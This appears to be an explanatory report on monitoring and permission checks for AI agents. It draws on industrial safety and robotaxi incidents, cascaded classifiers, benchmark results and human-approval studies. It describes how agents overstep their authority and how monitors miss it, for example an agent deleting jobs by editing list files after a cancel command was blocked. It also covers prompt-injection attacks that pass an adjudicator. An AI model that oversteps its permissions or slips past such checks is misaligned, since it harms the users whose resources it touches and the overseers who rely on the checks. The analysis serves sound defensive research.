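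Stopping a train is also safe only because the signals behind it hold back the next one. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent way to stop and wait. Shutting down a reactor ends the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat, initially about 6 or 7 percent of full power, and needs cooling long afterwards. When the earthquake struck Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors correctly shut down automatically. The tsunami then knocked out the power their cooling systems needed to keep them safe, and three cores melted.

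### Voting among redundant channels

Reactors and chemical plants usually measure a critical quantity, such as pressure, through several channels. Each channel is a sensor with electronics that turn its reading into a vote for or against a trip, which is an automatic shutdown. A channel can fail to vote for a trip when the plant needs one, or vote for one when nothing is wrong. These errors correspond to an action monitor's missed violations and false blocks.

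Suppose each channel has a 1 percent chance of missing a real demand and a 1 percent chance of tripping falsely during some period, and the channels fail independently. The results depend on how many votes the plant requires:

- **One-out-of-two:** either channel can trip the plant. It misses a demand only if both channels miss, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. But a false vote from either channel shuts it down, so the chance of a false trip is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent.
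- **Two-out-of-two:** both channels must agree to trip. The figures are reversed, with 1.99 percent missed demands and 0.01 percent false trips.
- **Two-out-of-three:** any two channels can trip the plant. An error of either kind requires at least two channels to be wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent.

With two channels, a designer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A third channel makes both rare. It also lets technicians remove a channel for testing while the plant runs, but they must decide how to count the missing vote. If it counts as a vote to trip, one more vote is enough, and the remaining pair works as one-out-of-two. If it counts as a vote against, both remaining channels must agree, and the chance of missing a demand rises to 1.99 percent. The same choice would arise with three action monitors whenever one returned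 undecided, so voting doesn't remove the need for a default.

### When the channels fail together

These figures assume that the channels miss independently. Suppose instead that one in ten of a channel's misses comes from a cause that affects every channel at once, such as a technician calibrating all the sensors with the same faulty gauge. Each channel still misses 1 percent of demands, but the shared cause alone makes the whole system miss 0.1 percent. One-out-of-two now misses about 0.11 percent instead of 0.01, and two-out-of-three about 0.12 percent instead of 0.03. Even with ten channels, any one of which could trip the plant, the system would miss 0.1 percent. If every miss had a shared cause, the rate would stay at 1 percent however many channels were added.

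Plant designers therefore try to use several channels that differ from one another. They may measure both temperature and pressure, buy sensors from different makers, and run the cables through separate rooms.

Diversity is harder to achieve in software. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. They ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody.

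Action monitors built on similar language models have more in common than those students did. They may have been trained on much the same text, so a command disguised well enough to fool one may fool the others. If they receive the same input, they also lack the same facts. Voting among copies can remove random variation in their answers, but it doesn't correct the errors they share.

The early version of Anthropic's classifier described in the first section let through 17 percent of a small set of overstepping actions and blocked 0.4 percent of harmless ones. Suppose an organisation added a second monitor with the same error rates and let either one block an action. If their errors were independent, both monitors would miss about 3 percent of the overstepping actions, and false blocks would roughly double to 0.8 percent. If both monitors missed the same actions, the miss rate would stay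 at 17 percent, and false blocks could still double. The organisation can measure this overlap by running both monitors on the same overstepping actions and counting those that both let through.

### The Simplex design

Engineers can also pair a complex controller with a much simpler one. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better, but nobody can verify it fully. The simple controller does less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine within safe limits if the machine is in a suitable condition when it takes over. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller when necessary. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) describes Simplex as a forerunner of its own layer for supervising robots.

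The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 10 metres a second. Its simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take half a second to respond. The robot covers 5 metres before braking begins and needs another 10 metres to stop (its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). The decision module must therefore switch at least 15 metres from the wall. If it switches at 12 metres, the robot hits the wall at about 5.5 metres a second, even if the simple controller works perfectly.

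The limit also depends on how often the decision module checks. With one check a second, the robot can travel another 10 metres between checks, so the module has to switch at 25 metres. At twice the speed, the limit is 50 metres even with continuous checks.

The decision module needs information about the machine's state and what the simple controller can do from there, but not about how likely the complex controller is to make a mistake. Because the module must act before the outcome is clear, it will sometimes take over when the complex controller would have handled the situation.

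### The Cruise car that pulled over

Driverless cars have more than one possible safe state. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the robotaxi company filed with the US road-safety regulator, says its cars could respond to a collision by pulling over out of traffic or by stopping and staying where they were. The software chose between them based on the type of collision, its apparent severity and who else was involved.

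On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise (2024) released a reconstruction by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The Cruise car was travelling at 18.6 miles an hour when it hit her, a quarter of a second after it began to brake. It would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting her, and she landed in its lane at about that moment. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

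The car stopped within two seconds of the impact. It then moved forward again, reaching 7.7 miles an hour and dragging her about 20 feet.

Exponent traced this second movement to the car's software, which had an inaccurate position for the pedestrian and wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. That classification triggered a pullover instead of an emergency stop. The manoeuvre should have ended immediately because the car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. One of the car's cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

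A much simpler check eventually stopped the car. One rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state that required an immediate stop. The car stopped three seconds later. The check did not depend on identifying what was under the car, but it worked too late to prevent the dragging.

The software had made a firm but wrong classification, so a rule for undecided cases would not have applied. An interlock might have helped by preventing the car from moving again after it hit a person until something established that nobody was underneath. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have known that there had been some kind of impact and would have investigated before driving on.

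Cruise updated the software and reported that the car would have stayed put with the new version. It estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is so rare that road testing can easily miss the fault.

### The Waymo cars that waited

Staying put was the right response for the Cruise car, but it did harm in the same city two years later. On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed, a precaution introduced early in the company's deployment.

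In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) stated that its cars wait until a remote worker answers their requests, which normally happens promptly. The cars had few problems during the first hours of a power outage. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total overstates the problem with dark signals because it includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the basic driving rule worked most of the time. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a March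 2026 city hearing, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third at the electrical substation where the outage began. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The city acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

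Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable rule for one car at one broken signal, but it depends on few cars needing confirmation at once. The power failure left a large part of the fleet needing it at the same time. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure".

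The outage also threatened Waymo's ability to recover the cars. Waymo's facilities lost power, so the company began recalling cars at about 3 p.m. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that cellular networks also went down, although Waymo attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests. The stopped cars also obstructed each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

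Stopping can be more dangerous for a car at an intersection than for a train at a red signal, because nothing holds back the traffic behind the car and an ambulance may need the space. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is, how long it stays there and how many other cars have stopped nearby.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars need fewer confirmations at individual signals. This removes some human checks, which matters because a dark intersection may have a police officer directing traffic, as some did that evening. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported in November 2026 that the company had issued a recall partly over manually controlled intersections. The recall shows that such intersections remain difficult for the cars, though it doesn't show that the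 blackout update caused any errors.

### A governance layer for robots

Qin and colleagues built a supervising layer for embodied agents, which are AI agents that control robots or other machines. The layer checks each proposed action before it runs and keeps watching while the robot carries it out. The initial check can return allow, deny, escalate or modify. "Modify" is a middle option between allow and deny, in which the robot performs a restricted version of the action, for example by gripping with less force or moving more slowly when people share the space.

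If the layer crashes, it fails closed and halts everything. Qin and colleagues warn that this "may itself cause failures in time-critical operations". They didn't test such a crash, but their argument is sound, because a robot arm that freezes while holding a heavy object over somebody is unsafe. They recommend a separate watchdog for the layer. For reflexes such as avoiding an imminent collision, they suggest protection in the low-level controller or hardware interlocks, since a supervising layer may be too slow.

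They tested the layer on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base, in 1,000 randomised trials per method. It stopped 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions before they began and blocked no legitimate ones. They attribute this partly to the simulation's unusually clear line between legitimate and unauthorised actions. During execution, the layer missed 38.7 percent of violations.

That last figure is weak evidence about real robots. Qin and colleagues set in advance the probability that the simulated watcher would detect each violation, which averaged 60 percent across four environments, so the result largely reproduces the setting. When they raised the setting to its maximum, detection rose to 96.4 percent and no unsafe action continued. They expect higher sensitivity to cause more false alarms, but they don't report false-alarm rates for the different settings.

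Qin and colleagues note that a violation missed at one check may be caught at the next. If each check independently has a 60 percent chance of catching a violation, three checks would catch 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6 percent. But repeated checks can all fail for the same reason, and then repeating them doesn't help. The watcher found only 24.8 percent of cases in which a person came too close, mainly because most environment settings switched that check off.

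Rollback, which means returning to an earlier safe condition, was also unreliable. It succeeded in 53.3 percent of cases, partly because some actions could not be reversed. For actions that could be reversed, about one attempt in ten failed, a rate that was again built into the simulation.

### What carries over to software agents

The railway comparison works best for a single action that has not started. While the enforcement point holds the command to delete `billing-test`, the branch is unchanged, and in most projects keeping it another day does no harm. The enforcement point can therefore hold the deletion while a question about the branch's creator is unanswered, just as a signal stays red when its battery is dead.

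The comparison with these safety systems fails when stopping an agent partway through a task would cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database. It has switched off the old database and is about to switch on the new one when the monitor cannot decide whether to allow that step. Blocking it would leave the shop with no working database. The agent's designers would have to define safe stopping points themselves, such as before the move begins and after the agent has copied and checked the records. The monitor should decide whether to allow the remaining steps at one of those points, before the agent switches anything off.

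A small, tested script that reconnects the old database could serve as the simple controller in a Simplex design. It would work only if the monitor intervened before the agent deleted that database. Similarly, if a bank can recall a transfer only until the evening, an alarm at midnight comes too late to recall it.

Monitors for software agents also lack the reliability data that the voting calculations need. Plant engineers can test a pressure sensor repeatedly and draw on records from many similar ones. Few organisations have enough examples of forbidden actions to measure a monitor's miss rate as accurately. That rate can also rise when the agent changes or an attacker studies the monitor for weaknesses.

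Independent channels are easier to build from different kinds of evidence than from more language models. A language model could judge what the user meant by "clean up old branches", an ordinary program could look up who created `billing-test`, and the project server could enforce its own list of protected branches. These checks can still fail together if, for example, the program and the server rely on the same outdated record, but a misleading sentence in the request would not affect all three.

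A safe state is often easier to create in software than in a reactor or a car. For example, the enforcement point could archive the `billing-test` branch for 30 days before deleting it, so that a colleague who still needed it could restore it in a minute. This is a form of Qin and colleagues' "modify" response.

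## Automatic second checks before a human is asked

While the enforcement point holds the command to delete `billing-test`, other software can check it before anyone interrupts the user. Designers usually build this as a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute decides the clear cases and passes only the rest to a slower check that uses more.

A cascade saves the most time when few actions need the slow check. If the fast check takes time *a*, the slow one takes time *b*, and a share *q* of actions goes through both, the average time per action is *a* + *qb*. For example, if the fast check takes 1 millisecond, the slow check is a model that takes 2 seconds, and 5 percent of actions go to the model, the average is about 0.1 seconds.

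The arrangement also limits which mistakes the slow check can correct. It never receives the actions that the fast check allowed, so it can't catch any violations among them. In many designs, it receives only actions that the system would otherwise block. It can then reduce false blocks by releasing some of those actions, but it can't reduce missed violations and may add to them.

### Scoring shell commands: CARE

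Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a checker that works through each shell command in five steps:

1. It removes simple disguises, such as encoded text or a command wrapped inside another, without running anything.
2. It gives the command four risk scores between 0 and 1, based on its structure, the kind of operation, the files it touches, and its resemblance to known attacks.
3. It adds the scores, with a weight of 0.1 for structure and 0.3 for each of the others. It allows the command if the total is below 0.15 and denies it at 0.35 or above. Anything in between gets a "warn", which is an undecided verdict.
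4. It blocks some undecided commands at once because one piece of evidence is strong enough alone. For example, the command may write to a protected location or touch a file that holds passwords.
5. It sends the other undecided commands to a language model, along with the evidence. This judge must answer allow or deny, and its instructions are to deny when unsure.

One test command set a script to run whenever the shell closes, a trick that attackers use to keep access to a machine. Its operation score was 0.60 and its other scores were zero, so the total was 0.3 × 0.60, or 0.18. No single piece of evidence was strong enough to block the command, but the judge identified the trick and denied it.

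Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. When CARE blocked every undecided command, it caught 75.9 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked six harmless ones. With the judge switched on, CARE sent it 23 of the 549 commands, caught the same share of dangerous ones, and blocked three harmless ones. That difference of three commands could easily be due to chance. The average time per command rose from 0.34 to 2.32 milliseconds.

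The other 53 dangerous commands never reached the judge because they scored low enough to be allowed outright. Lowering the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 would have flagged all but seven of the dangerous commands, but also 76 harmless ones.

When Liu and colleagues switched off the fourth step's rule about sensitive files, 88 commands went to the judge instead of 23. The judge released 13 dangerous commands that the rule would have blocked, and the detection rate fell to 70 percent.

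Using the judge did more harm in a test on 600 attack commands that a language model had written. Liu and colleagues took the commands that CARE allowed, ran them in an isolated container, and counted how many attacks succeeded. The count was 224 when every undecided command was blocked and 315 when the judge was used instead. Liu and colleagues think this may be because the same model wrote the attacks and served as the judge. If so, this is another case of two components failing for a shared reason. Liu and colleagues recommend leaving the judge out where preventing harm matters more than avoiding false blocks.

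CARE also never sees the user's request. It can recognise that deleting `billing-test` is destructive, but not whether the user asked for it.

### Matching an action to the user's request: SIEVE

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) starts from the request instead. It defends agents against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail, document or web page that the agent will read.

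Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a graph of the expected tool calls, their order, and the expected source of each argument. If the user asks the agent to read a bill and pay $50 to the account named in it, the graph contains a reading step followed by a payment step. The payment step fixes the amount at $50 and requires the account number to come from the bill.

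An ordinary program compares each proposed action with this graph and returns one of three results:

- **Pass:** the action matches exactly one expected step, and every argument has the expected value. The action runs.
- **Deviation:** the action matches no expected step, or an argument has the wrong value, such as a payment of $80.
- **Unresolved:** the action matches several steps, or the program can't work out what an argument should be. This happens if the account number is somewhere in a page of free text, because the program has no rule for finding it.

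Agents often have good reasons to change a plan as they learn more, so SIEVE sends deviations to an adjudicator instead of blocking them immediately. It sends unresolved actions there too. The adjudicator combines four scores between 0 and 1. A language model estimates how necessary the action is for the user's task, which counts for 70 percent of the total. The relevance of the agent's stated reason, the reliability of the source and the safety of the tool count for 10 percent each. SIEVE approves the action if the total is 0.8 or above, blocks it if the total is 0.5 or below, and otherwise asks the user.

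For example, suppose the adjudicator rates a money transfer at 0.9 for necessity, 0.8 for relevance and 0.5 for its source. SIEVE gives money transfers the maximum risk, so the tool adds nothing. The total is 0.63 + 0.08 + 0.05, or 0.76, and SIEVE asks the user. If the adjudicator had rated necessity at 1.0, the total would have been 0.83 and the transfer would have run. A tool's risk can lower the total by at most 0.1, so a confident mistake about necessity can outweigh it.

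Liang and colleagues compared SIEVE with a version that sent every monitored action to the adjudicator. On tasks without attacks, SIEVE made 43 percent fewer calls to the adjudicator, and both versions completed 97.5 percent of the tasks. This result doesn't show whether SIEVE stops as many attacks as the other version.

In a separate test, 19 of 320 attacks (5.9 percent) succeeded, compared with 33.1 percent without a defence. All 19 succeeded because the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar entry, which the attacker had changed to an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. The adjudicator approved the action, and it had no information that distinguished the false entry from a real one, so a more capable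 model would have had the same problem. Liang and colleagues note that even the user might not have known the original instruction. With an authenticated copy of the entry, the adjudicator could have detected the change.

### A filter followed by reasoning: Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode uses one language model for both of its stages. In the fast stage, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the model flags an action, it receives the same input again in the second stage and is told to reason carefully before deciding. A flag from the fast stage therefore works like an undecided verdict, although it isn't labeled as one.

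Anthropic published results for each stage in March 2026:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Violations missed, in 52 real cases of overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| Violations missed, in 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The filter alone would stop about 850 of every 10,000 harmless calls, which would make the agent tiresome to use. The second stage releases about 810 of them and leaves about 40 blocked. It also releases roughly one in nine of the overstepping actions the filter catches, which lowers the share blocked from 93.4 percent to 83 percent.

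With only 52 cases, these figures are rough. Nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 9 to 30 percent (95 percent confidence interval). The second stage released only five or six of the violations the first stage had caught, so the true share it releases could plausibly be anywhere from one in twenty to one in four. The test on leaked data is larger and gives a firmer estimate of about one in 25. But it used invented attempts to send data out, and in real cases of overstepping it is often harder to tell what the user agreed to.

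Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how common violations are. It lowers the false-block rate by 8.1 percentage points but raises the miss rate by 10.4 points. With the illustrative costs from the branch example, 1,000 for a missed violation and 10 for a false block, it reduces the total cost as long as fewer than about 0.8 percent of actions, or one in 130, are violations. The true share is probably lower in ordinary coding but could be higher when an agent is under attack.

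#### Approval that covers less than it seems

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the project's history on the server. The classifier identified the danger but treated the request as permission. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

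This may be why the second stage misses more than the first. A model that reasons about a flagged action looks for reasons to allow it, and a long session usually contains some sentence that resembles approval. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The second stage, like the first, doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands, so it can't work out who created `billing-test` by reasoning more. Anthropic tested a version that received the agent's messages and the tool results, but it did worse on the overstepping cases. Anthropic suggests that the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent's own account of events more influence.

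These are early results. By August 2026, Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, and it blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands in a comparison with human reviewers, described in the next section.

### Why a stress test found 81 percent missed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, reports a much higher miss rate for the same product. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services and remove stored files. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 would have affected a target outside the user's authority, and auto mode let 115 of them (81 percent) run.

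Much of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from employees' real sessions. AmPermBench's cases were designed with vague requests and with permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so the name of a job the user owns may differ from the name of a colleague's job by one letter. Ji and colleagues say the two rates are not directly comparable.

Another reason is that many actions never reached the classifier. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. In AmPermBench, some of those files were the live lists of jobs and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual program for cancelling a job, it removed the job from the list. The agent made 93 edits of this kind, and all 51 of the forbidden ones went through. In one example, the classifier blocked a command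 to cancel a job, but the equivalent edit to the list ran unchecked.

The classifier did badly even on the 160 actions it reviewed. It missed 64 of 91 forbidden actions (70.3 percent) and blocked 22 of 69 permitted ones (31.9 percent). In the branch tasks, which all used ordinary Git commands that the classifier reviews, it missed 17 of 22 forbidden deletions. It rarely flagged a command that deleted one precisely named branch, but it flagged commands that deleted several at once more often. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier was reacting to the size of the operation instead of checking whether the user had authority over each target.

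A further difficulty is that the answer key includes limits that the requests don't state, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reran the tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, and the answer key allowed only the user's own files, though the request didn't say so.

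Some of the 81 percent may therefore reflect missing rules more than poor judgement. Missing rules only partly explain Claude Code's result, though, because its policy treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised. A classifier that applied this policy strictly would have blocked many of these actions without knowing the hidden rule.

### Looking up a fact or asking for another opinion

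A second check can use information the first lacked, or apply a different model to the same information. Yang and colleagues tested both on the actions they had recorded.

They first sent each product's original requests for a verdict to a stronger model from the same company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but this was because the stronger model refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

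They then varied the information. For this they used one common checking procedure with several models, and measured how often it missed a forbidden action with and without a sentence stating what the user was allowed to touch:

| Information given to the checker | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and commands | 58% | 9% |
| Tool outputs as well | 62% | 2% |
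| Tool outputs and current details of each target | 59% | 1% |

Facts alone did not reduce misses, because the checker had no rule that made them relevant. Shan and colleagues' test for missing facts would show that knowing a colleague owns a file matters only if the user's permission is limited to the user's own files.

Once the checker had the rule, adding the outputs of earlier queries reduced the share of forbidden cancellations it missed from 60 percent to 4 percent. The outputs helped because a command to cancel a job often contains only the job's number, and the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query.

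Even a checker with the right information can reach the wrong verdict. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Most of its explanations cited small or reversible damage. SIEVE's weighted total has a similar weakness, because a strong score on one measure can offset a weak score on another. A designer who wants to require authorisation has to check it separately from the other measures.

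Yang and colleagues took the stated limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which real users' instructions seldom are. Stating the limits also helped the agents. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the limits in the request, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

#### Ways to fetch the missing fact

A monitor can look up some facts itself. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a judge that reviews each tool call. When a necessary observation is missing, the judge can name a read-only step to take first. For `billing-test`, that step would be looking up who created the branch. Git lets anyone who saves a change enter any author name, so the server's log of who uploaded the branch is better evidence than the author name in Git.

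Other facts concern what a command will do. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the approver a short report of the effects. In one example, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, and auto mode allowed it. The trial run showed that the tool also replaced a source file with a comment. In another, a database update also deleted three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The trial runs raised the cost per task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. But the method needs a realistic copy to run in, and many projects have no spare copy of a shared server like the one that holds `billing-test`.

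Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened it, also mainly by giving it more context, including the file and repository checks mentioned in the first section. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic changed some rules at the same time, so the extra context may not account for the whole improvement.

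The monitor can get a fact without seeing everything the agent has read. An ordinary program can return just the creator's name or the state of the files, which leaves an attacker far less room for planted instructions than a whole web page does. *ToolFence* also labels each argument as coming from the user's request, the output of a named tool, or the model itself. Such a label would help with the gap Anthropic accepted in its own design, because a classifier could tell that a job number came from a query without reading the query's results.

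#### When the second check gives no answer either

A cascade needs a rule for when to stop. A time-out may justify another try, but if the server's log has no entry for `billing-test`, repeating the query won't create one. Claude Code can now have Anthropic's server review actions instead of sending its own requests to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code returns to its own classifier if the server doesn't review the session, but denies an action if the server is reviewing the session and gives no verdict on that action.

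Blocking the action is a reasonable last step when a short-lived fault prevents a verdict, but it is less useful when the missing information is the user's intention, which a second model can only estimate.

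## Escalating the decision to a human

Escalation puts the question to someone with the authority to answer it. The user who typed "clean up old branches" can explain what they meant, and the owner of a policy can fill a gap in it. Tallam treats escalation as a defined step in which the system suspends the action, sends a request to a higher authority and resumes only after that authority responds.

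### From the question to the deletion

Suppose the monitor returns "undecided" on the command to delete `billing-test`. The enforcement point is already holding the command and must now save it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, stores the tool's name, its arguments, the records they refer to and the risk assessment. The agent gets a reference number for the pending request and can carry on with other work.

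The request then goes to an approver. In *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, an organisation decides in advance who answers each kind of request, how long they have, and what happens if they don't answer in time. In its worked example, when an agent proposes a purchase order of €50,000 or more, the software suspends the order, notifies the procurement managers and gives them 600 seconds to answer. For the `billing-test` branch, the right approver may be its creator instead of the user.

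The approver can approve the action, refuse it or change it. A change can introduce a new violation, for example if the approver widens the command to cover a second branch. *SARC* therefore runs a changed action through all the checks again.

An approval should release only the command that the approver saw. If the agent describes its command as "remove a stale test branch" and then submits something broader, nobody has reviewed the command that runs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed an approval screen that shows the tool, file and recipient as a trusted recorder captured them, rather than as the agent described them. The system checks again if any argument changes after the review.

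#### Checking the facts again before the action runs

An approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Bhadane and colleagues give the example of an insurer whose AI agent can settle claims under $5,000 on its own. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the insurer pays it, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent issued it, but the claim now needs a senior reviewer.

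Bhadane and colleagues separate an approval, which is a recorded decision, from an allowance, which is current permission to proceed. Their controller stores every fact the decision depended on and withdraws the allowance if one of those facts changes, but not if anything else does.

In a replay of 42 scripted cases, the controller found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held 14 of the actions before they ran and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so it could not have found any. The replay shows that the mechanism works as designed, but a simple check of the amount just before payment would also have caught the $7,200 estimate.

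Two other designs send the approved action back through the decision point. *Faramesh* (2026) records the human's approval as a new fact and evaluates the action again, so the approval alone does not authorise the action. *Right to History* (2026) resubmits the action to the full set of checks because the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait. It also marks the action as approved, which switches off the rule that caused the hold and would otherwise send the action straight back to the approver.

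A colleague could still upload new work to `billing-test` between the last check and the deletion. Bhadane and colleagues require that no relevant event can occur in that gap. Git can enforce this for a branch if the delete command includes the identifier of the last commit the approver saw. The command then fails if the branch has changed.

#### When nobody answers

A request to a human needs its own time-out rule, separate from the monitor's fail-open or fail-closed default. That default covers software failures, but a request can also go unanswered when the software works, because the approver is asleep or busy. An organisation might reasonably let routine calls run during an outage, but it has less reason to run an action that a working monitor has already flagged as doubtful.

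Most published designs deny the action if the approver doesn't answer. *SARC* and *Right to History* both treat silence as a refusal. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing agents' actions, also recommends denial. When an action is on hold until more information arrives, it forbids allowing the action by default after a time-out. The main reason, given in *SARC*, is that escalation would stop working whenever the approvers were overloaded if silence counted as approval. An attacker could also time a request for the middle of the night.

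Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests the opposite for reversible actions, which would run after a short countdown unless the user cancels them. That would suit archiving an e-mail, but not deleting a branch that has no backup.

How long the monitor should wait for a human depends on the action. *SARC* ties the limit to how long the action can still be easily undone, which makes sense when a human is reviewing an action that has already run. For a suspended action, the limit should depend on how long the delay is harmless, which is until Monday for `billing-test` but less for a half-finished database move.

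The record should also show whether the human refused or did not answer in time. In *SARC*, the agent makes a new plan after a refusal, but its run ends after a time-out. If an approval arrives after the time limit, it is safest to require a new request, since the facts may have changed.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

The most direct evidence on human reviewers comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

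The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they caught. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

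The testers would have added little as a second check. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers caught 6 of them. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The design limits what the study can establish. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, and people guarding their own code might check commands more carefully. Every substituted command was dangerous, so a tester who refused everything would have had a perfect score, and the study doesn't compare how often people and the classifier block harmless actions. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who didn't, which could explain part of the decline.

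The study also tested routine permission prompts, not escalations of undecided actions. Nothing on the screen marked the dangerous command as doubtful. A monitor that asks only when it is undecided sends fewer requests and can explain why it is asking, which might make people more attentive. But its requests would be harder to judge than a clearly dangerous command.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. "Serious" here means damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

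Reviewers did better in two smaller experiments. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 7 went beyond what the user had requested, for example by reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that went too far.

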